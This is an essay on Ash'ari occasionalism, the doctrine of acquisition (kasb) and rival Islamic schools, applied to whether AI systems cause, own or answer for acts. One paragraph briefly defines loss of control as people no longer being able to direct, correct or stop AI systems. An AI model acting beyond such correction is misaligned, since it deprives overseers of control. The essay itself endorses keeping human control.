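# Ash'ari Occasionalism, the Acquisition Doctrine and Machine Agency

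## The theological schools and the question about machines

Ash'ari theology, one of the main schools of Sunni theology, is named after Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, a tenth-century theologian of Basra in Iraq. Ash'aris hold that God alone creates every event, including human actions. Philosophers call this position occasionalism, because created things serve only as the occasions on which God acts. Ash'aris also believe that God will judge people for what they do. They reconcile the two beliefs with the doctrine of acquisition (*kasb*), which holds that God creates an act in a person and the person acquires it. Two rival schools, the Mu'tazila and the Maturidis, gave people a larger part in their own acts.

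Since about 2023, a few scholars have turned to these doctrines to ask what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is doing when it appears to act. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article from the American University of Sharjah, lists five such studies from 2023 to 2025 and criticizes most of them for staying with general ethics and not using the theologians' own concepts. The criticism is fair, and the omission is unfortunate, because the concepts fit the question rather well. Classical theologians argued at length about what a body must have before it can act, and about who is responsible for a harm that follows an act at a distance.

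### Kalam and the dispute over human action

*Kalam*, which means "speech", is the branch of Islamic learning in which theologians argue about doctrine from reason as well as scripture. Cambridge Muslim College dates its beginnings to the eighth century, when Muslims were defending the oneness of God and the prophethood of Muhammad in discussions with people of other religions. Early works often keep the form of a debate, following the pattern "if someone says this, I answer that", and each school refined its terms in response to the others' objections. A separate tradition, *falsafa*, developed among readers of Aristotle, who held that natural things have causal powers of their own.

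Human action was a problem for the theologians from the start, because scripture seems to support opposing views of it. In the Qur'an God is the creator of everything, and the verse that Ash'aris usually quote applies this to conduct: "God created you and what you do" (37:96). The Ash'ari theologian al-Baqillani (d. 1013) cited it along with a saying of the Prophet that God created every craft and its craftsman. But the verse was open to dispute, because Abraham is addressing people who carve idols, and the Arabic can also mean "what you make".

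Other verses hold people accountable. One begins, "God charges no soul save to its capacity", and goes on to give each soul what it has earned (2:286). The Arabic verbs for "charges" and "earned" share roots with two technical terms of the later dispute, *taklif* (obligation) and *kasb* (acquisition), respectively.

The debate was also political. Oasis' *Muslims and Free Will* connects the fatalism of the first Islamic century with the violence of the period, and notes that the Umayyad caliphs in Damascus excused their conduct by saying that God had decreed it. Towards the end of the seventh century a group of theologians there, the Qadarites, replied that God delegates the power to act to human beings. A letter to the caliph 'Abd al-Malik, attributed to the preacher al-Hasan al-Basri (d. 728), contains the argument, often repeated by later writers, that God does not decree what he forbids,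 so a wrong comes from the person who commits it. Recent scholars doubt that al-Hasan wrote the letter, but it remains one of the earliest systematic treatments of the subject.

### Four answers

The starkest answer was compulsion (*jabr*). Jahm ibn Safwan (d. 746) taught that only God may be called an agent and that human beings have no power to act. Later writers called people who held this view the Jabriyya, which was mostly a term of abuse and never the name of an organised school. The twelfth-century historian of sects al-Shahrastani divided the Jabriyya into a pure kind, who deny that people have any power, and a moderate kind, who grant them a power that has no effect. The moderate position closely resembles how many Ash'aris describe their own, and the Mu'tazila called the Ash'aris Jabriyya.

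The Mu'tazila gave the opposite answer, that human beings bring their own acts into being. Their main concern was God's justice, and they argued that a just God would not punish people for acts he had produced himself. Tradition names Wasil ibn 'Ata', a native of Basra who studied under al-Hasan al-Basri, as the school's founder. *Origins and Development of Systematic Theology* gives his dates as 699 to 748. Abu 'Ali al-Jubba'i (d. 915), his son Abu Hashim (d. 933) and above all 'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025) later developed the school's teaching into a system, for which 'Abd al-Jabbar's many volumes are the fullest source.

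Sunni scholars eventually dropped Mu'tazili theology, but it survived among Shi'is. Its closest heirs are the Zaydis, a Shi'i community in northern Yemen. Lucas and Almahatwary, in *Zaydī Shīʿism*, describe how a Yemeni judge, Ja'far al-Buhluli, collected Zaydi and Mu'tazili books in Iraq and Iran from about 1151 to 1159, and how Yemeni scholars built on them over the next three centuries in works that Zaydis still study. Twelver Shi'is, the largest Shi'i group, have their own formula, "neither absolute compulsion, nor absolute delegation". Its official reading is still that of al-Mufid (d. 1022), which leans towards the Mu'tazila in holding that God neither creates human acts nor wills the wicked ones.

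Al-Ash'ari began as a Mu'tazili but broke with the school. He died in 324 AH (935/936 CE). He put God's power first, arguing that every event must depend on God, or God would be weak, and that a person can therefore only acquire an act. Thiele (2016), in *Conceptions of Self-Determination in Fourth/Tenth-Century Muslim Theology*, credits Dirar ibn 'Amr (d. about 815) with bringing the term "acquisition" into technical use more than a century earlier.

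The school then went through two periods, which the encyclopedia article *Ashʿarīyah* divides at about the beginning of the twelfth century. Al-Baqillani and al-Juwayni (d. 1085) belonged to the classical period and argued in the older idiom of Basra. Al-Juwayni's student al-Ghazali (d. 1111) began the later period, in which Ash'aris adopted the logic and vocabulary of the philosophers. The Seljuk vizier Nizam al-Mulk (d. 1092) helped the school by appointing many Ash'ari masters to chairs of law in the colleges he founded.

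Ash'ari theology remains active today. Ahmed (2023), in *The Revival of Ash'ari Theology*, lists among its institutions al-Azhar in Egypt, al-Zaytuna in Tunisia, al-Qarawiyyin in Morocco and the official fatwa houses of Southeast Asia. Scholars in Southeast Asia have been writing Ash'ari creeds since the mid-eighteenth century, mainly in Malay, according to the University of Exeter's *The Ash'ari creed in Southeast Asia across the Centuries*. The Turkish state's catechism, reproduced in Manas University's *Denominations of faith b): Ash'ariyya*, counts almost all Muslims of the Maliki school of law and three quarters of those of the Shafi'i school as Ash'ari.

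The Maturidis follow Abu Mansur al-Maturidi of Samarkand (d. 944), a contemporary of al-Ash'ari. They take a position between the Mu'tazilis and the Ash'aris, holding that the person chooses and God creates the act in accordance with that choice. Most Muslims of the Hanafi school of law are Maturidi in theology. The same catechism, in Manas University's *Denominations of faith c) Maturidiyya*, places them in Turkey, the Balkans, Central Asia, China, India, Pakistan and Eritrea, and estimates that Hanafis make up at least half of the world's Sunnis. If that is roughly right, a very large share of Sunnis belong to a tradition in which a person's choice affects which act God creates, and it would be a mistake to treat the Ash'ari view, on machines or anything else, as "the Islamic view".

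### Atoms, accidents and the people under obligation

Mu'tazilis and Ash'aris disagreed about human acts but largely shared a physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Natural Philosophy and Natural Science* (2006) describes bodies in this physics as made of atoms, the smallest things that take up space. One argument for atoms imagines an ant crossing a sandal. If the sandal were infinitely divisible, the ant would first have to reach the halfway point, and before that the halfway point of that stretch, and so on forever. Ants do cross sandals, so the parts must be finite in number. Another argument compares a mustard seed with a mountain. If both had infinitely many parts, they should be the same size.

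The theologians held that all atoms are alike, so any difference between two bodies must lie in something present in their atoms. They called such things accidents and listed at least twenty-two kinds, including colour, taste and smell as well as life, power and willing.

In kalam, life is an accident, as whiteness is, whereas modern readers tend to think of life or will as something matter does once it is complex enough. A living hand and a stone consist of the same sort of atoms, but God has created life only in the hand. The theologians still had to decide whether an accident such as life can exist in any body or needs a suitable bodily structure (*binya*). Mariam al-Attar, in Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* (2026), reports that 'Abd al-Jabbar counted structure, with blood and breath, among the prerequisites of life, and that he took the living, able thing to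 be the whole composite body, with no separate soul inside it. Most theologians of both schools thought of human beings as bodies until the late eleventh century, when Ash'aris such as al-Ghazali, influenced by the philosophers, came to accept a soul distinct from the body. This change affects any argument about machines, because the question becomes which things God gives souls to, instead of which bodily structures are sufficient for agency.

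In classical Ash'ari teaching, atoms persist through many instants, but each accident exists for only one instant and God creates it anew. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* describes a stronger version, common among the theologians, in which God re-creates the atoms too.) Skin stays pale because God keeps creating paleness in it, and it reddens in the sun because God stops creating paleness and begins creating redness. Ash'aris call the regular order in which God does such things custom (*'ada*), and it fills the role that others give to natural causation. The Mu'tazila accepted much of this picture but made one large exception for human acts.

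Obligation (*taklif*) is the other piece of common ground. A person under obligation, a *mukallaf*, is subject to God's commands and answerable for obeying them. 'Abd al-Jabbar defined the *mukallaf* as someone capable, knowing, aware, living and willing. He tied each condition to the nature of a command, since God imposes an act only on someone who is able to produce it, knows how to carry it out, and can make it happen in one way and not another. Al-Attar adds maturity and an understanding of moral judgements. Small children are therefore exempt, as is anyone who cannot know what the command requires. Obligation also extends to jinn, the unseen creatures of the Qur'an, who are answerable to God as people are. Lucas and Almahatwary's summary of the Mu'tazili principle of justice traces all evil to humans and jinn.

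The schools differed about where obligation comes from. The Mu'tazila held that reason discovers it, since any person of sound mind can see that injustice is wrong, with or without a prophet. Ash'aris hold that good and bad depend on God's command, which people learn from revelation. The Leiden Arabic Humanities Blog's *Why Māturīdism?* illustrates the Maturidi position with the case of someone the message of Islam never reached. Ash'aris say that this person dies saved. Maturidis excuse only someone who dies before having time to reflect, because they think people can come to know God through reason alone.

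The schools disagreed more sharply about ability. Ash'aris held that God creates a person's power to perform an act only at the moment of the act, so an unbeliever whom God commands to believe does not have the power to believe at that moment. Opponents objected that God would then be commanding people to do what they cannot do. Ash'aris accepted that wording but distinguished between merely lacking a power and being positively incapable. The principle that obligation requires prior ability looks like common sense, and many people would want to apply it to machines, but it is a Mu'tazili principle that the largest rival school rejected.

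### Three senses of "agent"

Much of the confusion about whether machines act comes from the word "agent", which has at least three senses in this literature.

In the widest sense, an agent is anything that has effects. The Muslim philosophers used the word (*fa'il*) this way, applying it to natural bodies as well as to created intellects and God. Al-Kindi (d. 870), the first of them, gave the example of an archer who shoots an animal. The archer is the remote cause of the death and the arrow is the proximate cause, because the arrow makes the wound. The arrow is an agent in this sense, and so is any computer that opens a valve.

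A narrower sense of agency requires will and knowledge. Many early theologians held that an agent must know that it is acting and what will result, and they concluded that only God and human beings qualify. On this standard, an archer counts as an agent, unlike his arrow. But Thiele reports that the Mu'tazila of Basra counted a sleeping man's movements as his own acts because he has the power to perform them, even though he intends nothing. Other Mu'tazilis thought this absurd and insisted that an act requires a motive, even if the motive comes from a dream.

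The narrowest sense covers those whom one can properly praise or blame. A child who shoots an arrow at a neighbour's goat means to hit it and has some idea of what will follow, but is not under obligation. A well-known Mu'tazili passage argues that good and bad deeds must come from the people who do them, because we praise a benefactor and blame a wrongdoer but do not praise or blame anyone in that way for a beautiful or ugly face, which does not come from them. *Kalām, Humans and AI* quotes the passage as 'Abd al-Jabbar's. The book containing it was printed under his name, but Lucas and Almahatwary point out that it is a reworking by his Zaydi student Mankdim (d. about 1034).

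Al-Ash'ari held that only God is an agent or a creator, and that a human being is an acquirer. An Ash'ari who denies that a language model is an agent may therefore mean only that it lacks something humans also lack. A reader needs to know which sense of "agent" the speaker had in mind before treating the denial as a finding about machines.

Engineers mostly use the widest sense, with some additions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook calls an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, a definition that includes thermostats. In current usage, an "AI agent" is usually a language model that has tools and a goal and chooses its own next steps. AI systems now do work that used to take people years of training. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) mentions translation, coding, scientific reasoning, high-stakes decisions, and proofs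 of theorems that humans had failed to prove for decades or centuries. Nobody doubts that such systems have effects. An AI agent also chooses steps towards an end, which is at least the outward form of acting by will and knowledge.

Theological writing on AI has concentrated on whether machines have more than the form of agency, with mixed results so far. *Kalām, Humans and AI* concludes that present systems are not agents because they lack reason in the moral and spiritual sense, intention, and a soul. It argues partly from weak performance, describing most current systems as narrow tools that struggle outside their training data, which fits badly with its mention of AI proving long-unproved theorems. The points about intention and soul do not depend on performance and are harder to refute. The article also says that the Mu'tazila identified agency with origination, or bringing something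 about. It then grants that AI systems originate things, after earlier questioning whether they do, yet still denies them agency. A Mu'tazili could not consistently accept all of these claims.

Al-Attar is firmer still, holding that moral agency belongs to human beings and never to robots, "no matter how useful or advanced they become". Yet she also writes that 'Abd al-Jabbar's conditions for being a *mukallaf* (being able, knowing, perceiving, living and willing) apply whatever the agent's ultimate make-up, and the list does not include being human. Her case against robots rests on the vulnerability and need that give persons rights. That may be a good reason to withhold rights from a machine, but it does not show that a machine could never meet the conditions. Life looks like the condition most likely to exclude a machine, but she does not press that point.

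Fear of AI does not depend on how these questions are answered. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. This can happen even if a system is not blameworthy and has no will in any deep sense, provided its effects are large and the people in charge cannot change them. The definition concerns ordinary human control, such as a driver's control of a car, and leaves open who ultimately holds power. Occasionalists hold that God, not the driver, moves the car, creating the turning of both the steering wheel and the road wheels, but this does not entitle the driver to let go of the steering wheel.

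The doctrines therefore bear on three separate questions about machines: whether a machine causes anything, whether an act could be a machine's own in the way an acquired act is a person's own, and who is responsible for what a machine does.

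## Why Ash'aris hold that God alone causes events

Ash'aris came to occasionalism by working out what their ideas about God implied for everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on occasionalism credits Islamic thinkers with first stating the position explicitly, although the phrase "occasional cause" may be no older than Louis de la Forge, a seventeenth-century French philosopher. Ash'aris argued for the position from God's power, from the physics of accidents and from what a maker must know.

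### The argument from God's power

Al-Ghazali gives a full version of this argument in *Moderation in Belief*, his handbook of Ash'ari theology. Michael Marmura's article *Ghazali's Chapter on Divine Power in the Iqtiṣād* (online 2008) sums up the doctrine: God has one power, which directly causes every created thing, and not a collection of powers for different kinds of effect. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

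1. God's power extends to everything that could exist.
2. Any event in the world, such as the movement of a hand, is something that could exist.
3. So God has the power to bring the movement of the hand into existence.
4. If the owner of the hand could also bring that movement into existence, one event would have two possible makers, and each could will the opposite of what the other willed.
5. One event cannot have two possible makers.
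6. So God alone brings the movement into existence.

Premise 5 is the obvious one to dispute, and al-Ghazali defends it with an example in which God wills a hand to be still while its owner wills it to move. If both succeed, the hand moves and rests at the same moment. If both fail, it neither moves nor rests, which is just as impossible. Al-Ghazali rejects the reply that God's will would prevail because he is stronger. He argues that God's greater strength consists in his power over more things, which makes no difference to a single movement, because a power can either bring that movement into existence or not.

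A better reply available to the Mu'tazila was that God could stop the hand but leaves it to its owner, so the clash never arises. Ash'aris thought this put part of the world outside God's control and so limited his power. That is not obviously a limit, since a king who lets a governor run a province can still dismiss the governor. The two sides disagree about whether omnipotence means being able to do everything or actually doing everything, and people who think it means only the ability will not find the Ash'ari argument convincing.

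If fire burned cotton by necessity, God could not bring the two together without the cotton burning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ash'aris could not accept this because they thought it incompatible with God's omnipotence.

### The argument from accidents that do not last

The next argument depends on the physics of atoms and accidents.

1. An accident, such as a colour or a motion, exists for only one instant.
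2. A body that stays white therefore has a new accident of whiteness at every instant.
3. Something has to bring each new accident into existence.
4. The previous accident cannot do it, because it no longer exists.
5. The atoms cannot do it, because they are all alike and could not account for the difference between a white body and a black one.
6. So God does it.

The usual reason for premise 1 was that lasting would itself be an accident, and only atoms can have accidents. Whiteness is an accident, not an atom, so it cannot last. On this view, the world is a little like a film in which a ball flies towards a window in one frame and the glass is broken in the next. The ball on the screen did not break the glass, because each frame comes from the projector.

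The Mu'tazila of Basra rejected this physics, since they thought that colours and some other accidents do last. Even if one grants premise 1, the argument has a gap, because premise 4 excludes only earlier causes. Heat that exists now might still produce burning at the same moment. Ash'aris could hardly object to simultaneity as such, since they held that a person's created power exists at the moment of the act. To rule out simultaneous causes, they have to rely on the argument from God's power.

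### The argument from knowledge of detail

The last of these arguments is the most interesting one for a discussion of agency. *From stability to knowledge* (2024), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, reconstructs its history from al-Ash'ari to al-Ghazali. In its developed form it has four steps:

1. Whoever brings a thing into existence knows it in detail.
2. People do not know their own movements in detail.
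3. So people do not bring their own movements into existence.
4. Only God knows those movements in detail, so God brings them into existence.

Ash'aris found support for premise 1 in the Qur'an: "Does He who created not know?" (67:14). Al-Ash'ari's own version of the argument concerned belief. An unbeliever wants his unbelief to be good and true, but it turns out bad and false. Al-Ash'ari concluded that someone else, who knows the unbelief as it really is, must have made it.

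Premise 2 is hard to deny. Someone who walks across a room cannot say which muscles contracted, in what order or by how much. Al-Ghazali adds examples from animals. A newborn finds the breast, a spider spins a web regular enough to impress an engineer, and bees build hexagonal cells. Among the shapes that fit together without gaps, he explains, the hexagon is closest to a circle and so wastes the least room. Bees have not studied geometry, so he infers that the knowledge behind the honeycomb belongs to God, who made it.

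European philosophers later used nearly the same reasoning. Arnold Geulincx, a seventeenth-century follower of Descartes, made it a maxim that if you do not know how a thing is done, you do not do it. Scribano's *Quod nescis quomodo fiat, id non facis. Occasionalism against Descartes?* traces the underlying problem to the ancient physician Galen's treatise on how the foetus forms, which reached Latin readers only in 1535.

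Premise 1 is more doubtful. An Aristotelian will say that fire burns things without knowing anything, and a Mu'tazili can say that walking requires only a general knowledge of how to walk. The best Ash'ari answer is that a maker has to settle everything about what he makes. A hand can move at countless speeds and along countless paths, and whoever creates one of these equally possible movements must know which one it is. This is plausible if making something means selecting it from alternatives, but a believer in natural causes will deny that fire selects anything.

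The argument would not exclude a being that knew every detail of what it did. A computer program might be such a being if a complete record of its own operations counted as knowledge. An Ash'ari would then need the argument from power to deny that the program made anything.

### Fire and cotton

These arguments all start from theology or a theory of matter, but the most famous Ash'ari argument starts from what people can observe. Its main target was Avicenna (Ibn Sina, d. 1037), the most influential of the Muslim philosophers, who held that natural things necessarily produce their effects when the conditions are right.

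Al-Ghazali opens the seventeenth discussion of *Tahafut al-Falasifa (Incoherence of the Philosophers)* by denying that causes and effects are necessarily connected. He argues that if two things are distinct, the existence of one does not require that of the other. He applies this to drinking and the quenching of thirst, sunrise and light, medicine and recovery, and even beheading and death. In his view, God decreed that he would create these things together but could create either without the other.

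Al-Ghazali uses the example of a piece of cotton that burns when it touches fire. He holds that God blackens the cotton and separates its parts, either directly or through angels. The philosopher says that the fire burns the cotton, but al-Ghazali replies that the only evidence is that people have seen cotton burn at the moment of contact. This shows that the burning happens at contact, but not that the fire causes it or that it has no other cause.

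A man who has been blind from birth, and has never heard of day and night, regains his sight one morning. He sees colours and assumes that opening his eyes produces them. He believes this until sunset, when the colours disappear although his eyes are open, and he discovers the sun's role. People can detect a hidden cause when it stops working. If the cause behind every event never stopped, nobody would notice it, and they would credit whatever was visible nearby.

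The philosophers could not easily dismiss this, because they already believed something similar. Avicenna's school taught that bodies only prepare matter to receive new forms, and that an angelic intellect, the "Giver of Forms", then supplies them. Al-Ghazali also points out that no one thinks a father makes his son's sight or hearing, although the father's part in conception regularly comes before them.

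The example shows that observation is compatible with God being the only cause, but it doesn't show that he is. Al-Ghazali does say that fire, being inanimate, has no action, but he bases this on his definition of an agent, not on watching cotton burn. Avicenna had already conceded that the senses lead "only to concomitance", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meaning that they show things occurring together. He thought reason could then infer a causal power. If scammony, a plant used as a purgative, is regularly followed by purging, this cannot be chance, so scammony must have a power to purge. An Ash'ari can agree that the regularity is not chance but say that its cause is God, who always does the same thing, so the regularity alone cannot settle which of them is right.

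### The book that becomes a horse

Al-Ghazali states his opponents' objection that if nothing in the world requires anything else, it seems anything might happen next. A man who left a book at home would have to say he does not know what is there now. The book might have become a horse that is fouling his library, and his jar of water might have become an apple tree. When he meets a stranger, he should wonder whether the stranger was a piece of fruit in the market that morning. There might be wild beasts and raging fires in front of him that he fails to see because God has not created the sight of them in him.

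Al-Ghazali replies that these things are possible but that we know they are not happening. God could turn the book into a horse, but he creates in us the knowledge that he has not done so. Repeated experience of the same order fixes the expectation in our minds. Al-Ghazali compares this to a prophet who knows that a certain traveller will not come home tomorrow, even though the traveller's return is possible. If God breaks the usual order to perform a miracle, he also stops creating the knowledge that such a thing does not happen, so nobody is left believing something false.

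The first half of this is surely right. People know many things whose opposites are possible. Someone can know that a friend did not move house overnight without proving that the friend could not have. Al-Ghazali uses "possible" to mean roughly "conceivable without contradiction", and many things that are possible in that sense are not worth worrying about. The claim that God creates the knowledge is harder to assess, because a person would feel just as sure if God had created only a strong conviction.

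Al-Ghazali holds that even God cannot make a contradiction true, so God cannot make a thing both black and white all over or put one person in two places at once. Nor can God create a will without any knowledge of what it seeks, because "will" means seeking something known. Al-Ghazali also says that God cannot create knowledge in inanimate matter, but only because "inanimate" means lacking cognition, so a stone that acquired knowledge would no longer be inanimate.

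Al-Ghazali's opponents ask whether God could move a dead man's hand so that it wrote whole volumes, with the eyes open and fixed on the page, although the man had no sight or power. If so, they say, orderly work would no longer be a sign that the worker knows anything. Al-Ghazali answers, in a long passage quoted in Ibn Rushd's *Tahafut al Tahafut (The Incoherence of the Incoherence)*, that this is possible, though contrary to the usual course of things. The orderly writing would still come from someone with knowledge, because God would be the writer. He adds that we know the difference between a shiver and a deliberate movement from our own experience, and that when we see other people's orderly movements, God gives us the knowledge that there is a power behind them.

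### Custom, prediction and science

This "usual course of things" is custom, and people who have seen enough of it can predict what comes next. A doctor who prescribes a purgative and a cook who lights a stove both rely on custom, and neither needs to believe that the drug or the flame has any power of its own.

In a preface to the *Incoherence*, al-Ghazali accepts the astronomers' account of lunar eclipses. The moon goes dark when the earth comes between it and the sun, and astronomers can calculate when this will happen, how long it will last and whether it will be total. He thinks their evidence leaves no room for doubt. He argues that anyone who thinks religion requires rejecting it harms religion, because people who have checked the calculations will begin to doubt their faith instead. The only question that matters to him here is whether God made the world, and the number of heavenly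 spheres is no more relevant to that than the number of layers in an onion.

An Ash'ari can accept an ordinary science textbook as a description of God's custom, and has the same grounds as anyone else for trusting a bridge, a vaccine or a tested AI system on its record. Ash'aris disagree with the philosophers about why the regularities hold. They also applied the idea of custom to thinking. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preprint that applies kalam and Sufi thought to machines, al-Ash'ari held that God usually creates knowledge in a person who has reasoned well, just as he usually creates burning where there is fire, but may choose not to. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210), a later Ash'ari theologian, thought that sound reasoning always leads to knowledge.

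The preprint goes further and concludes that all laws of nature, including those of biology and intelligence, must be probabilistic, since God must be able to change how even an isolated system behaves. This does not follow. A law is probabilistic if exceptions occur at some rate, as when a certain share of atoms decays every hour. Custom does not require such a rate. A man who has walked to work every day for thirty years could take the bus tomorrow, but this does not give him a fixed daily probability of taking it. Likewise, God might keep a regularity without exception for a million years and remain free to end it. Al-Ghazali's remarks on eclipses would make little sense if he had thought the laws of astronomy were probabilistic.

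The same preprint argues that machines are unlikely ever to understand anything, because God's custom seems to be to create high-level understanding only in humans. It adds the qualification "unless He decides to create it in machines", which is important for an Ash'ari because an argument from custom is based only on what God has done so far. Such an argument can show that machine understanding would be surprising, but it cannot rule it out, and it would have to be revised if God did create understanding in machines.

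### Ibn Rushd's objection

Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), known in Latin as Averroes, was a judge from Muslim Spain and a commentator on Aristotle. He thought this way of talking was sophistry and accused the theologians of denying aloud what they believed. His main objection was that there is no knowledge unless things have natures.

Ibn Rushd argues that a thing's nature makes it act in its own particular way and gives it its name and definition. Fire, for example, is the thing that heats and burns. If it had no action of its own, nothing would distinguish it from water, and in the end all things would be one thing, or nothing. To understand something is to grasp its causes, so whoever denies causes also denies that anything can be understood. He adds that anyone who denies all necessary knowledge must admit that this denial is not necessary knowledge either.

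He then asks what "custom" ("habit" in the English translation) means. It might be a habit of God's, but agents acquire habits by repetition, and God acquires nothing. It might belong to the things themselves, but lifeless things do not have habits, and philosophers call a regular tendency in a lifeless thing a nature. Or it might be our own habit of expecting things, which is simply the mind's normal activity.

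He also rejects al-Ghazali's claim that God creates in us the knowledge of what will not happen. Knowledge has to match something in reality. If each event and its opposite are equally possible, and only an unconstrained will decides between them, there is nothing for the knowledge to match. The world would be like a country under a tyrant who follows no rule or custom, where nobody could know what the tyrant would do next.

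Ibn Rushd's objection was religious as well as scientific. Mehmet Fatih Birgül observes that the denial of causality became for Ibn Rushd a major theme in the philosophy of religion. Theologians inferred a wise maker from the order of the world. Ibn Rushd thought that if things have no fitting actions of their own, the world contains no wisdom from which to infer such a maker.

Al-Ghazali died before Ibn Rushd was born, so an Ash'ari reply has to draw on what al-Ghazali had already written. The charge that he abolished necessity altogether is unfair. He denied it only between distinct events in nature and kept logical necessity, as his list of impossible things shows. An Ash'ari can also say that our knowledge matches God's decision. God will not turn the book into a horse tonight, so the belief that he will not is true. Ibn Rushd excludes this answer by defining habit as something acquired,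 but Ash'aris used the word to mean the order that God has chosen to keep. Ibn Rushd himself quotes the Qur'an's statement that there is no alteration in God's course, which an Ash'ari could use as a reason to rely on custom. The comparison with a tyrant also assumes that a ruler who could do anything will behave erratically, but many powerful people have regular habits.

Appealing to natures also does not give Ibn Rushd the certainty he wants. He admits that fire may fail to burn something coated with talc, and that any two things stand in countless relations, some of which may block an action. A philosopher who predicts that cotton will burn therefore assumes that nothing unknown will prevent it, which is much like assuming that God will follow his custom.

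Ibn Rushd's objection about explanation is stronger. A philosopher asked why fire burns cotton but not stone can look for a difference between cotton and stone. An Ash'ari can describe the regularity down to the accidents in each atom, but the reason for it is always that God willed it. Avicenna had made this point more carefully. Davlat Dadikhuda's *Avicenna on nature's existence* explains that he accepted that a being beyond the world takes part in producing the effect, but argued that the effect must occur because of some property in the body, which makes a real contribution.

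Al-Ghazali answered demands of this kind by saying that a will needs no such property to guide it. In the first discussion of the *Incoherence*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he describes a hungry man in front of two equally good dates. The man will still take one, because the function of a will is to pick out one thing from others just like it. Ibn Rushd replied that the man is really choosing to eat instead of going hungry, and does not care which date he gets. That seems a fair description of the man's motive, but it doesn't explain why he took one date and not the other.

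### Was al-Ghazali a strict occasionalist?

Al-Ghazali may not have held the view he is famous for. After defending God's freedom not to burn the cotton, he offers a second answer that concedes much to the philosophers. Even if fire has a nature and burns any two similar pieces of cotton alike, he argues, miracles are still possible. When Abraham was thrown into the fire and survived, God may have confined the heat to the fire itself or given Abraham's body a quality that resisted it. People can sit unharmed in a furnace if they cover themselves with the right mineral (talc in one translation, asbestos in another), and anyone who had not seen this would call it impossible. God could also have turned Moses' staff into a serpent just by speeding up the natural process in which earth becomes plants, animals eat the plants, and new animals come from their seed.

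Ibn Rushd took this as a surrender. Modern scholars disagree about it. Marmura reads al-Ghazali as a strict occasionalist who granted the natures only for the sake of argument, and finds his real view in *Moderation in Belief*, where God's power is the direct cause of everything. Richard Frank, in *Creation and the Cosmic System* (1992), argued almost the reverse, that al-Ghazali had quietly adopted most of Avicenna's cosmology, in which God acts through a fixed chain of created causes, while keeping the Ash'ari vocabulary. Frank Griffel, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali*, holds that al-Ghazali left open whether God creates each event directly or through secondary causes, and thought that neither reason nor revelation settles the question. Verza's *Quando o fogo não queima, quando a decapitação não mata* offers a related reading of the seventeenth discussion.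 It argues that al-Ghazali compares two unproved accounts of causation and prefers the one with a place for God's will because it allows for miracles.

The *Incoherence* is hard to use as evidence for any of these readings, because al-Ghazali warns in a preface that he is attacking the philosophers and not defending any position of his own, so he may not have believed either of his answers about the cotton. Still, some of its phrasing favours Griffel. Al-Ghazali says that God burns the cotton either "directly" or through angels, gives the same two options for a son's life and senses and for miracles, and shows no interest in choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that he denies that fire *acts*, and that it is the *only* agent of the burning, which leaves room for fire to be some inactive kind of cause. *Moderation in Belief* is the better guide to what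 he taught as doctrine, and there Marmura has the stronger case, although Frank thought that even this book could accommodate secondary causes.

These readings differ about whether fire contributes anything when cotton burns, and they would differ in the same way about a computer. On Marmura's reading, a computer contributes nothing to the answer on its screen, while on Frank's it is a real intermediate cause through which God produces the answer.

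## How humans acquire acts that God creates

Al-Ash'ari thought everyone knows that a student who raises her hand in class is different from a patient whose hand trembles with fever, even though the two seem the same if God alone creates the movement of a hand. He based the doctrine of acquisition on that knowledge.

### The shiver and the walk

Al-Ash'ari makes his argument in *Kitab al-Luma'* ("Highlights"), a polemic that takes up Mu'tazili objections one after another. *Kitāb al-Luma‘ fī al-Radd ‘alā Ahl al-Zaygh wa al-Bida‘* (Kamarzaman, Mahmood and Azmi, 2018) gives the relevant chapter in Malay, and *Al-Ash'ari's Discussion of the Philosophical Problem of Free Will and Predestination* (Hussain, 1979) quotes from Richard McCarthy's English translation. Al-Ash'ari compares a man who comes and goes with a man who shakes from palsy or shivers from fever. The sick man's movement is necessary,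 meaning he cannot escape it however hard he tries, but the walker's is not. Al-Ash'ari says people know this difference directly and cannot doubt it.

He then reasons that the sick man is powerless over his shaking. If the walker were powerless too, the two men would be in the same condition, which they plainly are not. So the walker has a power the sick man lacks. The inference depends on the physics of atoms and accidents. The same leg can shake today and walk tomorrow, so the difference must come from an accident present on one day and absent on the other. The power is also distinct from the person, because someone capable by nature would never be incapable.

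The Mu'tazila drew a different conclusion from the same experience. In Hussain's account, they argued that a man feels he can move or not move as he wishes, and that this feeling would be inexplicable if he lacked the power to produce what he wants. Al-Ash'ari replied that the shiver is forced and the walk is not, but that God creates both. He argued that we know God created the shiver because it begins to exist and needs a time and a place, and that the same is true of the walk.

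An opponent in the *Luma'* suggests that God creates a sick man's shiver because the man has no control over it, while a movement that someone controls falls outside God's creation. Al-Ash'ari answers that nobody could then be sure that God creates even the shiver. His opponents admit that God could give an angel the power to shake a sick man, and by their reasoning the shaking would then not be God's creation. The same doubt would extend to the stars, which might have some other mover. The argument works only against people who already believe that God moves the stars, as al-Ash'ari's opponents did.

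The felt difference between walking and shivering is good evidence that there are two kinds of movement, but much weaker evidence about what makes them different. Walking would feel the same whether the walker's power produced each step or God created the power and the step together. Al-Ash'ari therefore could not rule out the Mu'tazili explanation with the shiver argument alone and needed his arguments from God's power.

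### Raising a hand

The student's raised hand shows how acquisition is supposed to work:

1. The hand rests on the desk. God creates the rest in it at every instant, and the student does not yet have the power to raise it.
2. At the next instant, God creates in her the will to raise the hand, the power to raise it and the upward movement. The power and the movement are both in the hand.
3. The student is the one who moves, because the movement exists in her body. She is also its acquirer, because it occurs with a power that God has created in her.
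4. These accidents last only for that instant. If the hand keeps rising, God creates a new will, power and movement for the next part of its path.

Al-Ash'ari defines acquiring an act as having it come from oneself "in virtue of a created power". God creates the movement but does not move, because the movement is not in him. He also does not acquire it, because his power is eternal rather than created. Giving the student power over the act does not reduce God's power over it, just as giving her knowledge does not reduce his knowledge.

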